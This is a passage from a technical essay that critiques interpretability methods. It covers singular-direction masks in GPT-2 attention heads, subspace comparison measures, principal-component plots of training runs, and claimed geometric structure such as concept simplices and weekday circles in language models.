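KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ Σ m

The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the masked model assigns the same probabilities as the original. The second is an L1 penalty, with λ = 0.00015, which increases with every mask that stays open.

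The resulting map has a strip of cells for each head, with one cell per direction, coloured by mask value. On the indirect object task, the name movers, backup name movers and S-inhibition heads have several bright cells each, while heads outside the known circuit are almost blank. This agreement with earlier work is some evidence that the method works, but little evidence about the individual directions, because the earlier work identified whole heads.

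| Task | Directions removed (%) | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3 | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2 | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8 | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. In the pronoun task, it completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Exact match seems to be the share of prompts on which the masked model and the full model give the same top answer.

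The paper describes the impact of pruning on the last two tasks as minimal, but an exact match of 0.33 doesn't support that for greater-than. The score doesn't show that the task failed either, because any number above 14 is correct in the example, and the masked model could answer 30 where the full model answers 28. The results table doesn't include the obvious measure, the probability that each model puts on valid years.

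Even after this pruning, roughly 3,200 directions remain for the indirect object task, 1,800 for greater-than and 1,200 for pronouns. The paper also gives a "full" sparsity of 98.7 to 99.5 per cent, but about 200,000 of the 240,000 directions in its denominator have a singular value of zero, so they had no effect even before pruning.

### Why the map looks sparse

A sparsity penalty produces blank cells whether or not the model's computation is sparse. Suppose that closing one mask from 1 to m raises the divergence by ½a(1 − m)², where a measures how much the task needs that direction. Adding the penalty λm and minimising gives

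m = 1 − λ/a if a > λ, and m = 0 otherwise

With the paper's λ, the mask is 0.95 for a direction with a = 0.003, 0.5 for one with a = 0.0003, and exactly zero for one with a = 0.0001. A gradual decline in importance therefore appears as a few bright cells on a blank background. The optimiser closes most of the 37,000 masks because the penalty for leaving them all fully open would be about 5.6, far more than the divergence of 0.21 that results from closing most of them.

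The map is most misleading for directions that do the same job. Suppose two directions push towards the right answer with strengths 3 and 2, and a total push of 3 is enough. Keeping only the stronger one, with a mask value of 1, adds a penalty of λ, while setting both masks to 0.6 gives the same push with a penalty of 1.2λ. The map will therefore show one bright cell and one blank cell, although the original model used both directions.

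Something like this may have happened in the greater-than task. In head 9.1, direction 26 gives its highest score to the digits of the year on 90.9 per cent of prompts and direction 59 does so on 81.8 per cent. The mask is 0.00003 for the first and 1 for the second. In head 6.9, directions 7 and 18 both favour the year on 83.3 per cent of prompts, with masks of 0.000007 and 0.15. (All the percentages for head 6.9 are multiples of one sixth, so the sample may have been tiny.)

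A blank cell also means different things in different maps. When a mask in a query-key matrix is zero, Ahmad and colleagues remove that direction. In the output-value and MLP matrices, they instead replace the direction's activation with its activation on a corrupted prompt, a version of the original changed just enough to alter the answer. A direction that is equally active on both prompts can therefore have a mask of zero however much it contributes.

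In the paper's pronoun task, the first output-value direction of head 11.7 has a singular value of 22.07, more than twice that of any other direction in the table, and its largest loadings are on "herself", "Her", "her", "hers" and "She". Its mask is 0.000013. The average activation is 0.755 on masculine prompts and 0.774 on feminine ones, so the head writes a vector of length about 17 along this direction in both cases, and the person's gender changes that length by only 0.4. The direction therefore makes a large contribution that doesn't help to choose between "he" and "she". A reader with only the word list would take it for the model's main feminine direction, and a reader with only the mask map would think it does nothing.

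### Which controls could tell

According to the paper, the learned selection gives a substantially lower divergence than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or a random set, although none of its tables or figures gives the numbers. The first comparison is useful because it shows that the size of a singular value is a poor guide to how much its direction matters for a task. But the optimiser chose the learned set by minimising this divergence, so its advantage over two sets that were not optimised is expected.

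A stricter control would keep the optimiser and change the directions. A head's matrix is a sum of 64 simple matrices, and the singular value decomposition is one of infinitely many ways to write that sum. The researcher could randomly rotate the 64 directions within the head, train new masks, and compare the divergence at equal sparsity. If the divergence were no higher, the sparse map would reflect the penalty and the head rather than anything special about the singular directions. Retraining the masks from other starting values would show whether the same cells have high mask values each time.

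### Three directions in head 9.6

Ahmad and colleagues interpret three of head 9.6's query-key directions in detail.

| Direction | Reading | Mask | Score terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start of the sequence | 0.53 | very high for the first token, negligible or negative for the rest |
| 7 | entities versus actions | 0.64 | entities +3.52 ± 1.42, actions −4.44 ± 0.68 |
| 28 | named entities | 0.97 | first mentions 4.05 to 5.68, second mentions 2.07 to 3.69 |

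(The paper prints the first token's advantage in direction 1 as 20–25 × 10⁻²⁵, which is practically zero and must be a misprint.)

Direction 7 has the clearest numbers. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", it adds 2.87 to the score of "Jerry" and 2.78 to that of "Mary", but subtracts 4.33 from "went" and 4.17 from "gave". The average gap between entities and actions is about 8. The head divides its scores by √64 = 8 before the softmax, so this direction alone makes the head attend to a name about 2.7 times as strongly as to a verb, a noticeable preference but too weak to exclude verbs.

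The interpretation of direction 28 has weaker support. Function words such as "the" (0.50) and "of" (0.15) score low, as expected from the label. But "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, above the second mentions of "Kevin" and "Marilyn" at 2.07, and "to" scores only slightly lower than those mentions, at 1.93. First mentions also come earlier in the sentence, so the direction might respond to position, or to being near the start of a list, as much as to names. Replacing the first name with an ordinary noun would help separate these possibilities.

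Direction 1 probably reflects a general behaviour, since the team finds the same first-token pattern in other heads and on other tasks. A description of head 9.6 should include it, but it explains little about how the head moves names.

Some of the other labels look doubtful. In head 10.0, direction 20 gives the indirect object the higher score in 54 to 59 per cent of cases. The paper describes this as closely mirroring the model's success rate, although the full model's accuracy in the results table is 79 per cent. If the comparison is between the two names, guessing would give 50 per cent, and the best of 64 directions that ranked the names at random on 1,000 prompts would reach about 54 per cent. A researcher who searches a whole head for a direction with a certain preference has to allow for the number of directions searched.

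Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They analyse each matrix separately, so they can miss behaviour that arises between components. They have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions match meaningful subroutines, and their masks can scale those directions but not combine them into better ones. All their results come from GPT-2 Small on standard tasks. The masking objective rewards faithful output but doesn't establish what each direction causes.

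### What swapping the pronoun directions showed

They did test causal effects more directly in the pronoun task. For each gender-related output-value direction with a high mask value, they replaced its activation with its average over prompts of the opposite gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream.

At the directions' natural strength, the swap changed 83.5 per cent of "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7 per cent of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the singular values raised these rates to 100 and 67 per cent, and multiplying the values by five raised both rates to 100. The paper's claim of flipping pronouns "with perfect accuracy" depends on this amplification. Its largest effect, a fall from +2.5 to −42 logits in the gap between the right and the wrong pronoun on masculine prompts, required amplification by a factor of 20.

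The amplified results are much less informative than they look. These directions have large loadings on pronouns, and the team adds the change just before the unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits, so amplifying it enough has to change the pronoun. The natural-strength result is more informative, and suggests that the chosen directions carry most of what favours "he" and a much smaller part of what favours "she".

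### The end of the list that nobody prints

Reversing the signs of both the input direction u and the output direction v leaves the matrix unchanged, so the software may return either version. The tokens with the largest positive loadings are therefore at only one end of the direction, and which end that is depends on an arbitrary choice of sign.

The sign of the activation changes how the pronoun directions should be read. The second output-value direction of head 9.7 acts most strongly on feminine prompts, where it lowers masculine pronouns and raises whatever tokens are at the other end. Its average activation is −0.453 on those prompts and +0.115 on masculine ones. Its token list, "His, his, He, he, himself", would suggest only the label "masculine". The first direction of the same head lists "their", "Their" and "they", but its activation is negative for both genders, so it lowers plural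 pronouns.

The score terms for head 9.6 don't have this problem, because they multiply the u part by the v part and the signs cancel. But they do depend on the reading token. Another reading token could have the opposite sign on u, in which case verbs would score higher than names.

A short list also omits nearly all of the loadings. If the loadings of a random direction follow a bell curve, the largest of 50,257 will be about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean and the tenth largest about 3.5, so every direction has a top ten that stands out from the average token. Those ten tokens account for only about 0.3 per cent of the sum of squared loadings. They are also not independent evidence, because a model tends to give "she", "She" and "herself" similar vectors, so when one is high on the list, the others are likely to be too. Lists of the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron or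 feature have a similar weakness.

### When two singular values are nearly equal

Some directions are barely determined at all. Take the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1.00). Its singular values are 1.01 and 1.00, and its singular directions lie along the axes. Now put 0.01 in both empty places:

[[1.01, 0.01], [0.01, 1.00]]

For an input of length one, the output moves by at most 0.01. The first singular direction, however, turns by an angle θ with

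tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01 / (1.01 − 1.00) = 2

which makes θ about 32 degrees. A bar chart of its loadings would change from 1 and 0 to 0.85 and 0.53. If the singular values had been 2 and 1, the same disturbance would have turned the direction by 0.6 degrees. What counts is the size of the disturbance relative to the gap between neighbouring singular values. When two values are exactly equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane is as valid as any other.

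The gaps between singular values in GPT-2 are often small. The first two directions of head 9.7, which carry the "their" list and the "he" list, have singular values of 9.23 and 8.87. A disturbance of 0.36 between them, about 4 per cent of either value, would turn them by the same 32 degrees and blend the two lists. In head 11.8 the values fall from 6.52 to 4.32 over 17 steps, so neighbours are on average only 0.13 apart. The tables for head 9.6 list masks and scores but no singular values, so a reader can't judge how firmly direction 28 is fixed. A direction whose singular value lies above the noise range, like the outliers that Staats and colleagues plotted, may still be poorly fixed, because two outliers can be close to each other.

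A finished model's weights are fixed, so its singular directions are exact. But rounding the weights for storage or training for a few more steps could produce a different direction 28 in a head that behaves almost the same. This matters little if the aim is to compress this one model, but it is a serious problem for a researcher who claims that training gave the head a function and that direction 28 is that function.

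For augmented query-key matrices, the directions can change even when the behaviour stays exactly the same. The attention score between tokens i and j is

xᵢW_QW_Kᵀxⱼᵀ + xᵢW_Qb_Kᵀ + b_QW_Kᵀxⱼᵀ + b_Qb_Kᵀ

where b_Q and b_K are the query and key biases. The second and fourth terms are the same for every token j that the head could attend to, so they cancel in the softmax. The key bias could have any value without affecting a single prediction, but it is part of the matrix and shifts its singular directions. Setting it to zero before the decomposition would remove this arbitrary choice.

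### Comparing whole subspaces

Near-equal directions turn within the plane or larger subspace that they span together, and that subspace is stable as long as its singular values are well separated from the others. A researcher can therefore compare subspaces. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, do this for entire heads. If the columns of U and U′ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces of dimension m, the projection kernel is

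PK = ‖UᵀU′‖² = Σ cos² θᵢ

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries and the θᵢ are the principal angles. To find these, one takes the closest pair of directions in the two subspaces, then the closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on. The kernel is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and m for identical ones. If both come from the same set of perpendicular axes, it simply counts the axes they share. In the example above, the old and new first directions have a squared cosine of only 0.72, while the kernel for the plane of both directions is 2, the maximum.

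Yamagiwa and colleagues use the kernel to see which heads could pass information to each other. They compare the 64-dimensional subspace that an earlier head writes to with the one that a later head reads from. Two random subspaces of this size in GPT-2 Small would score m²/d = 64²/768, or about 5.3 out of 64. Among the highest-scoring pairs is a link from head 8.10, an S-inhibition head, to the queries of head 9.6. This link fits the 2022 circuit and doesn't depend on the choice of directions within head 9.6.

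The usual alternative is the composition score, which multiplies the two heads' matrices and measures the size of the product relative to the sizes of the factors. The two measures agree well over all pairs of heads, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3 per cent by either measure. Some of that drop comes from the selection, since a pair that qualifies on one measure can score low on the other. Still, a diagram shows only the top pairs (here the top 20 for each type of connection), so the choice of measure largely determines which connections the reader sees. Circuit graphs with a pruning threshold have the same problem.

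Yamagiwa and colleagues prefer the kernel because large singular values can dominate the composition score. Richard Wang objects that the kernel throws away the singular values, so a direction that the head barely uses counts as much as its strongest one. His coupling coefficient C extends the composition score to all components, and

C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos² θₖₗ

where pₖ and qₗ are the shares of squared singular values that belong to direction k of the reader and direction l of the writer, and θₖₗ is the angle between them. This seems the better choice for most purposes. It gives strong directions more weight, and turning a pair with equal singular values doesn't affect it because both directions have the same weight. It also has an exact chance level: the average of C² under random rotation is 1/d. In the models Wang mapped, 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs are far from that level in one direction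 or the other. One group of heads that he found this way contains two of the three main name movers, and removing the group destroyed 94.7 per cent of the model's ability to copy from earlier text.

Both measures describe whole heads, so they can't replace an analysis of what happens inside one. But the same idea also works within a head. If directions 25 to 31 had similar singular values, the researcher could add up their score terms for each token and interpret the group. If only direction 28 separated names from other words, and the sum did not, a label based on that separation would be unreliable.

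### Naming directions in an image model

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) interpret singular directions in CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into one shared space. They decompose the output-value matrices of the 64 attention heads in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder, which gives 64 directions per head. They then describe the directions with short phrases that CLIP's text encoder has mapped into the same space.

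They found that listing the most similar phrases often gave an incomplete description. A direction for "a red apple" might be labelled only "apple" or "red" if the pool of phrases has no better match. Their method instead builds the direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases. It picks the best match, subtracts that phrase's contribution, and matches the next phrase to the remainder. With five phrases, the first direction of head 8 in layer 23 begins with "pink red" (0.31), "red telephone" (0.16) and "red and white factors" (0.15). The first direction of head 7 in layer 22 begins with "late december" and "winterwear".

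The weights improve on a bare list because they show how much each phrase contributes. But the selection rule favours phrases that resemble those already chosen. This makes the descriptions easier to read and more coherent, and a reader may mistake that coherence for a finding, as with the property that the penalty builds into the masks. Running the method on random directions would show how much of the coherence comes from the rule. The weights also can't be negative, so each description covers only one end of a direction, and the other end needs a separate description.

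Gentile and colleagues also have evidence besides the phrases. By strengthening or weakening individual singular values, they made CLIP less reliant on misleading cues and less sensitive to unsafe content, and improved its image classification without further training. They also report that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing directions and adds few new ones.

### Drawing all the loadings

A less misleading loading plot would start with a histogram of all 50,257 loadings, with a logarithmic count axis and labels for the extreme tokens at both ends. It would also show, behind this, the histogram for random directions in the same space. If the real direction has no longer tails than the random ones, its top ten tokens should not be given a collective name. Tokens that differ only in capitals or a leading space should share a label, so that readers don't mistake five spellings of one pronoun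 for separate findings.

Below the histogram, a plot of the average activation on each kind of prompt would show which end of the direction the model uses, and how often. Ahmad and colleagues already plot these averages, with standard deviations, for the pronoun directions. The sign of the activation has to match the sign of the loadings in the panel above.

The loadings need error bars too. Because the weights are fixed, the researcher has to create variation by adding noise of a stated size to them, say 1 per cent of each matrix's standard deviation. The researcher then repeats the decomposition a hundred times, with new noise each time, and plots the range of each labelled loading. Before plotting, the researcher has to match the directions across repeats and give them the same sign, or the loadings will average to about zero. Repeating the analysis on separately trained models would be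 a harder test.

A narrow strip beside the plot should show all of the head's singular values and mark the plotted direction, so that the reader can see the gaps to its neighbours. Where a gap is too small for the individual directions to be reliable under noise, the plot should show the subspace spanned by the group of directions, for instance by giving each token the length of its projection onto that subspace. This length has no sign and doesn't depend on which basis the software returned for the group.

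## Principal-component plots and the shapes random data produce

A principal-component plot shows where words, prompts or moments in training lie along two directions. Readers take a curve as a sign of a process with stages, sharp corners as a sign of categories, and a ring as a sign of a cycle. Random data can also produce curves and corners. Reading a ring as a cycle has better support, because when researchers moved a model's activations around one, the model's answers changed accordingly.

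### A parabola from a random walk

To plot a training run, a researcher saves the network's weights after every step, makes each copy a row in a table, and computes the table's principal components. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) trace this plot to a 2016 paper by Lorch. In 2018, another team noted that the first two components account for most of the variance. This does not by itself show that training explores only a couple of directions out of millions.

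Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out what the same plot looks like for a random walk, in which every step is an independent random vector. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to each other and almost equally long. The position after s steps is the sum of the first s steps, so if each step has length 1, the dot product of the positions after s and t steps is the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. These dot products determine the shape of the plot, and they depend only on the step numbers.

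The inverse of this table has 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side of it, apart from one corner. Multiplying a series by it takes second differences, and the series that second differences merely rescale are waves. Once the analyst has subtracted the mean position, the waves are cosines, and the score on component k after t of n steps is proportional to

(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

Second differences multiply this wave by 2[1 − cos(πk/n)], or roughly (πk/n)². Inverting that gives a variance proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k holds a share of

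6/(π²k²)

of the variance, which is 61 per cent for the first component, 15 for the second and 7 for the third. (The printed derivation divides by the variance around the starting point, which is three times too large, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. The result is correct.) If the analyst forgets to subtract the mean, the shares become 81, 9 and 3 per cent, so the caption should state which version it shows.

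When both coordinates of a moving point are waves, the point traces a Lissajous curve. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting component 2 against component 1 gives a parabola. Nothing happens to the walk at the parabola's vertex, halfway through training, but a reader could easily mistake the vertex for a turning point. Component 3 makes an S-shaped curve when plotted against component 1 and a loop against component 2.

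The curve also looks misleadingly smooth. Each step of the walk is perpendicular to the one before, but the plot hides these turns because the first two components preserve little of the distance between nearby positions. For two positions ten steps apart in a walk of 1,000 steps, they preserve at most about 3 per cent of the squared distance.

In a simulation with 1,000 steps and 10,000 dimensions, the scores differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines in most places. For the prediction to hold, the steps must have a mean of zero and a finite variance, and there must be many more dimensions than steps. The steps don't have to be normally distributed or equally large in every direction.

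### Where training departs from the walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the walk with the training of two image classifiers. One was a linear model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The other was ResNet-50-v2, a deep network with about 25 million weights, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. They analysed stretches from the beginning, middle and end of training. For ResNet, they first projected the weights onto 30,000 random dimensions to make the calculation feasible.

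In the middle of training, the ResNet plots look almost identical to those of the walk. The main difference is that component 1 has more variance, especially near the two ends of the stretch, which bends the tips of the parabola slightly outward. A steady drift has this effect because it adds variance along one direction and leaves the other components looking like a walk. The extra variance, which is largest at the end of training, suggests that ResNet kept moving in a consistent direction for long periods, which the parabola itself doesn't show.

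The linear model resembles the walk less. Its path was more directed early on and had largely converged by the middle of training, so the higher components looked like noise. From then on, a better comparison is a random walk in a bowl, where every step includes a pull of strength α towards the lowest point. A walk that starts at the bottom moves away freely for about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps. It then stays at a roughly constant distance from the bottom and, in a high-dimensional space, practically never returns. With α = 0.0001, the free movement lasts about 5,000 steps, so a plot of the first 1,000 shows the usual parabola. With α = 0.1, it lasts about five steps, and the curves are unrecognisable.

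Another reason plots of a whole training run differ from those of the simple walk is that training steps get smaller over time. When the researchers trained a regression model on artificial data, its step length decayed exponentially, and a random walk with the same decay gave very similar plots.

The comparison shows that the parabola is poor evidence about the path training takes. It doesn't show that training is random, since ResNet reached a validation accuracy of 71 per cent, which no random walk would. A graph of the distance from the starting weights would be more informative, because in the full space this distance grows with the square root of time for a free walk, grows in proportion to time for a steady drift, and levels off for a walk in a bowl.

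Activations can form similar curves whenever the data have an order and neighbours are more alike than distant items. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work that found that the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U shape inside GPT-2, and that this arrangement had no causal role in the model's answers.

### Categories as simplices and hierarchies as right angles

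Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious claim about shape in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. The paper won the best paper award at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, and they gave a talk on it at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

The claim concerns the last step of a language model, where the logit of a token is the dot product of a context vector and the token's unembedding vector. The paper says a vector ℓ_animal represents "is an animal" if adding it to the context vector makes animal words more likely without changing anything else, such as the odds of a mammal against a bird. This requires every animal word to have the same dot product with ℓ_animal. If the dot product were higher for "dog" than for "cat", adding ℓ_animal would also raise the odds of "dog" against "cat". With a suitable choice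 of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero with ℓ_animal.

A category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} is then a polytope with one corner for each member. For natural categories it is a simplex, which is a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. A poster by the same team, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, gives the condition for this: contexts must exist that give the members any desired set of probabilities. Hierarchies appear as right angles:

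ℓ_animal ⟂ ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal

ℓ_animal ⟂ ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal

Thus the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part, and moving towards "animal" favours neither birds nor mammals.

These angles exist only after whitening, which replaces the unembedding vector γ(y) of token y with

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

The formula subtracts the average token and then stretches or squeezes the space until the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. The model's predictions stay the same if the context vectors undergo the opposite transformation. But this is true of any invertible transformation, so the model's behaviour alone can't determine the angle between two words. Park and colleagues justify whitening with an earlier theoretical result that concepts that can be combined freely, such as gender and language, are perpendicular under a natural inner product.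 They use whitening to estimate that inner product. When they only subtracted the mean, the right angles between parents and children disappeared.

They tested the theory on Google's Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and obtained similar results with LLaMA-3-8B. They took 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of English words. For each category, they fitted the direction along which its words have similar values, far from zero. In the best-known plots, two fitted vectors define the plane. Most of the vocabulary forms a grey cloud at the origin, and the coloured animal words sit well away from it. These axes are fitted using the category labels, which principal components ignore, so a clean separation is much less surprising.

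### The same figures from nonsense words

Other researchers reran the published code on word lists that should not have produced the same geometry. With emotion words, they found the vectors for joy and sadness roughly perpendicular, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They also invented five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and again got right angles and simplices. The shapes appeared even when they replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with random numbers.

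A category vector can be made by averaging the whitened vectors of 100 random words. If scores along it are scaled so that these words average 1, then in 2,048 dimensions they score 1 ± 0.22 and the rest of the vocabulary scores 0 ± 0.22. The two averages are about four and a half standard deviations apart because each of the 100 words contributed to the axis that separates them from the rest.

Simplices are even easier to obtain. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. Random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never do either.

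The right angle between a parent and its child needs one more ingredient. Suppose that all word vectors are perpendicular and have squared length L, which is roughly what whitening does to unrelated words in a high-dimensional space. Let p be the average of a parent's N words and c the average of the n words that also belong to the child. Then

p · p = N × L/N² = L/N

c · p = n × L/(nN) = L/N

and so p · (c − p) = 0. The right angle therefore follows from nested word lists, whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues give essentially this argument in an appendix.

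High dimension alone doesn't bring the cosine between p and c − p close to zero. If p and c are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is −0.71. One of the paper's baselines replaces the parent with a randomly chosen category, which moves the cosine far from zero. The −0.71 result also weakens this baseline, because a nonsense hierarchy would pass the same test.

The emotion test is the weakest of the three challenges. Joy and sadness are both emotions, so they form a hierarchy, and the theory predicts that joy words score zero on the sadness axis. The nonsense lists and the random matrix are proper null models, and their plots look the same as those for animals. But these controls plot only the words used to fit the axes, so they don't test whether a category vector also works for other words.

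### Words outside the fit

Park and colleagues' best reply to this objection is a test on held-out words. They fitted each category's vector to 70 per cent of its words and projected the other 30 per cent onto it. The held-out words scored close to 1 for most categories, while random words scored close to 0. When the team shuffled the vocabulary, so that every word had some other word's vector, the held-out words also scored close to 0. A vector fitted to an arbitrary set of words can separate those words from others, but it doesn't predict where held-out members of the set will lie. The trained matrix therefore does contain directions for most WordNet categories.

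There is also good evidence that related categories are close together. In a heat map of cosines between category vectors, siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" have similar vectors, and shuffling makes these vectors almost perpendicular. The similarity between parents and children partly survives shuffling because their word lists overlap, so only the similarity between siblings counts as evidence.

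The evidence for the right angles is less clear. With complete word lists, the cosine between p and c − p was close to zero for both the real vocabulary and the shuffled ones. Park and colleagues therefore drew a separate 70 per cent sample for each category, which breaks the nesting. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vocabulary but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones, which they interpret as a sign that the angle reflects meaning.

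The −0.2 arises because sampling raises p · p to L/(0.7N) while c · p stays at L/N on average, which makes p · (c − p) negative. The expected cosine is −0.24 for a child with half as many words as its parent and −0.16 for one with a quarter as many. This doesn't happen with real categories because their words share a large common part, and the sampling error is small in comparison. The test therefore mostly confirms that the words of a category cluster, which the held-out words had already shown.

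A harder test would use a false parent made of two real but unrelated categories, such as mammals and tools. If their average vectors m and t have the same length, the false parent (m + t)/2 is exactly perpendicular to (m − t)/2, the difference between m and that parent. "Mammal or tool" would then pass the test as easily as "animal", so we could not use the right angle to tell a hierarchy from an arbitrary union.

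The paper's intervention is also inconclusive. Adding the plant-to-animal vector to the context changed the logit difference between plant and animal words by 5.13 ± 1.17, and the difference between mammal and reptile words by −0.06 ± 1.22. At the last layer, however, this change is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two word vectors, so it is the same for every context. The experiment therefore repeats the projection plot in other units. It also uses vectors fitted to the complete word lists. With a spread of 1.22, the odds between a typical mammal word and a typical reptile word still change by a factor of about three.

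Later work supports a more modest version of the claim. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives hierarchical geometry from how often words appear near each other. In word2vec, an older method for turning words into vectors, successive principal components separate the branches of a hierarchy from coarse to fine, and the same pattern appears in language models. The paper calls the geometry "real and robust" but concludes that it need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues studied only the unembedding layer and single-token concepts, which excludes names such as "Babe Ruth". It extends the search to intermediate layers.

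### Weekdays on a circle

Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped similar entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted their principal components. In GPT-2, three groups formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, all in order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

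They chose the clearest plane for each plot, usually components 2 and 3. Component 1 measures how strongly the group is active, and the circle's radius changes with it, so the full shape is closer to a cone. They also scored about a thousand groups on how hard each was to split into simpler features, and the three circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

The circular order of the days and months is very unlikely to be an accident. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, if direction and starting point don't matter, and twelve months in about 20 million. Inspecting four planes instead of one raises the chance of finding the weekdays in order by accident from 1 in 360 to about 1 in 90.

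But an ordered circle may only mean that neighbouring days have similar vectors. If the dot product of two days' vectors depends only on how far apart the days are in the week, the principal components are sines and cosines that repeat weekly. A sine and cosine of the same frequency have equal variance, so plotting one against the other gives a circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites two 2026 papers that trace such geometry to statistical regularities in the training data.

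This case differs from the others because it includes an intervention. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle, with the days at equal angles. To change Monday to Thursday, they computed Thursday's point on the circle, wrote it into the activation, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers of both models, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer, and usually more than replacing the five components.

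The team also ran the experiment with the plane that the autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral. The average logit gap between the original and the new answer was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted circle. A negative gap means that the new answer has the higher logit. When they applied each plane to layer 6, the fitted circle had no effect (0.03), but the autoencoder's plane still worked (−2.32). A plane found without the arithmetic task can therefore control the model's answer to that task, which is much stronger evidence than the shape.

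The intervention was necessary because a model can have these circles without being able to solve the problems. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems and 10 of the 144 month problems, about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral solved 31 and 125.

The intervention shows that the plane encodes which day it is, but it is weaker evidence that the model adds days by moving around the circle. One control would be to fit the circle with the days in scrambled order and see whether the intervention works equally well. Gupta and colleagues cite another 2026 study, which found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for the computation.

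### Seven positions or a continuous ring

Plotting the days of the week as a circle also suggests that positions between the days are meaningful. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral. Adding "very early" to a day moved its point towards the previous day, and adding "very late" moved it towards the next.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with more controls, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the points by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved them by similar amounts. About 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle.

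They then used prompts that ask for an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along the direction that separates "early" from "late", after removing the part of that direction inside the plane, changed the prediction by −1.8 or +1.1 hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not in the gaps between the days.

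Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the points moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed in line with one of the two days. In ordinary web text, the points for a single day at first seemed to spread into the gaps, with a typical scatter of 0.65 circle radii. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together. After the team subtracted that common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters remained.

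The effect of moving around the circle also depends on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 28, close to the output, the output changed smoothly, as another team had reported. At layer 2, it hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. They take this as a sign of seven discrete states, though they caution that nobody yet fully understands what causes such plateaus. They also expect that a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

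### Drawing the null projection beside the real one

A better principal-component plot would have two panels with the same scales, one for the data and one for a null model. For a training run, the null model is a random walk with the same number of steps and step lengths but random directions. The Marchenko-Pastur law would be the wrong reference because it assumes independent entries, whereas successive positions in a walk are almost the same. For word categories, the second panel should show nonsense lists of the same sizes, and both panels should mark the held-out words separately.

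Each axis label should give the component's share of the variance and the corresponding share in the null model. A random walk, for example, can produce a first component with 61 per cent of the variance. The baseline also depends on the number of points. The averages for seven weekdays have only six components, so the first two must hold at least a third of the variance. If the plot shows components 2 and 3, the caption should also describe component 1. Both axes should use the same scale. In a random walk, the scores on component 2 cover half the range of those on component 1, but plotting software often stretches them to fill a square.

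Finally, the researcher should compare distances in the plot with distances in the full space. One way is to make a scatter plot with one point per pair of items, with the true distance on one axis and the distance in the plane on the other. For a random walk, it would show that close neighbours in the picture are much further apart in the full space. Gupta and colleagues also checked the order of the weekdays by looking for the shortest closed route through the seven averages in the full activation space. The route visited the days in calendar order, so the order is a fact about the activations. The curve that joins the days is an interpolation, and the plot should show it as a dotted line or leave it out.

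## Top examples and synthetic images for a neuron or feature

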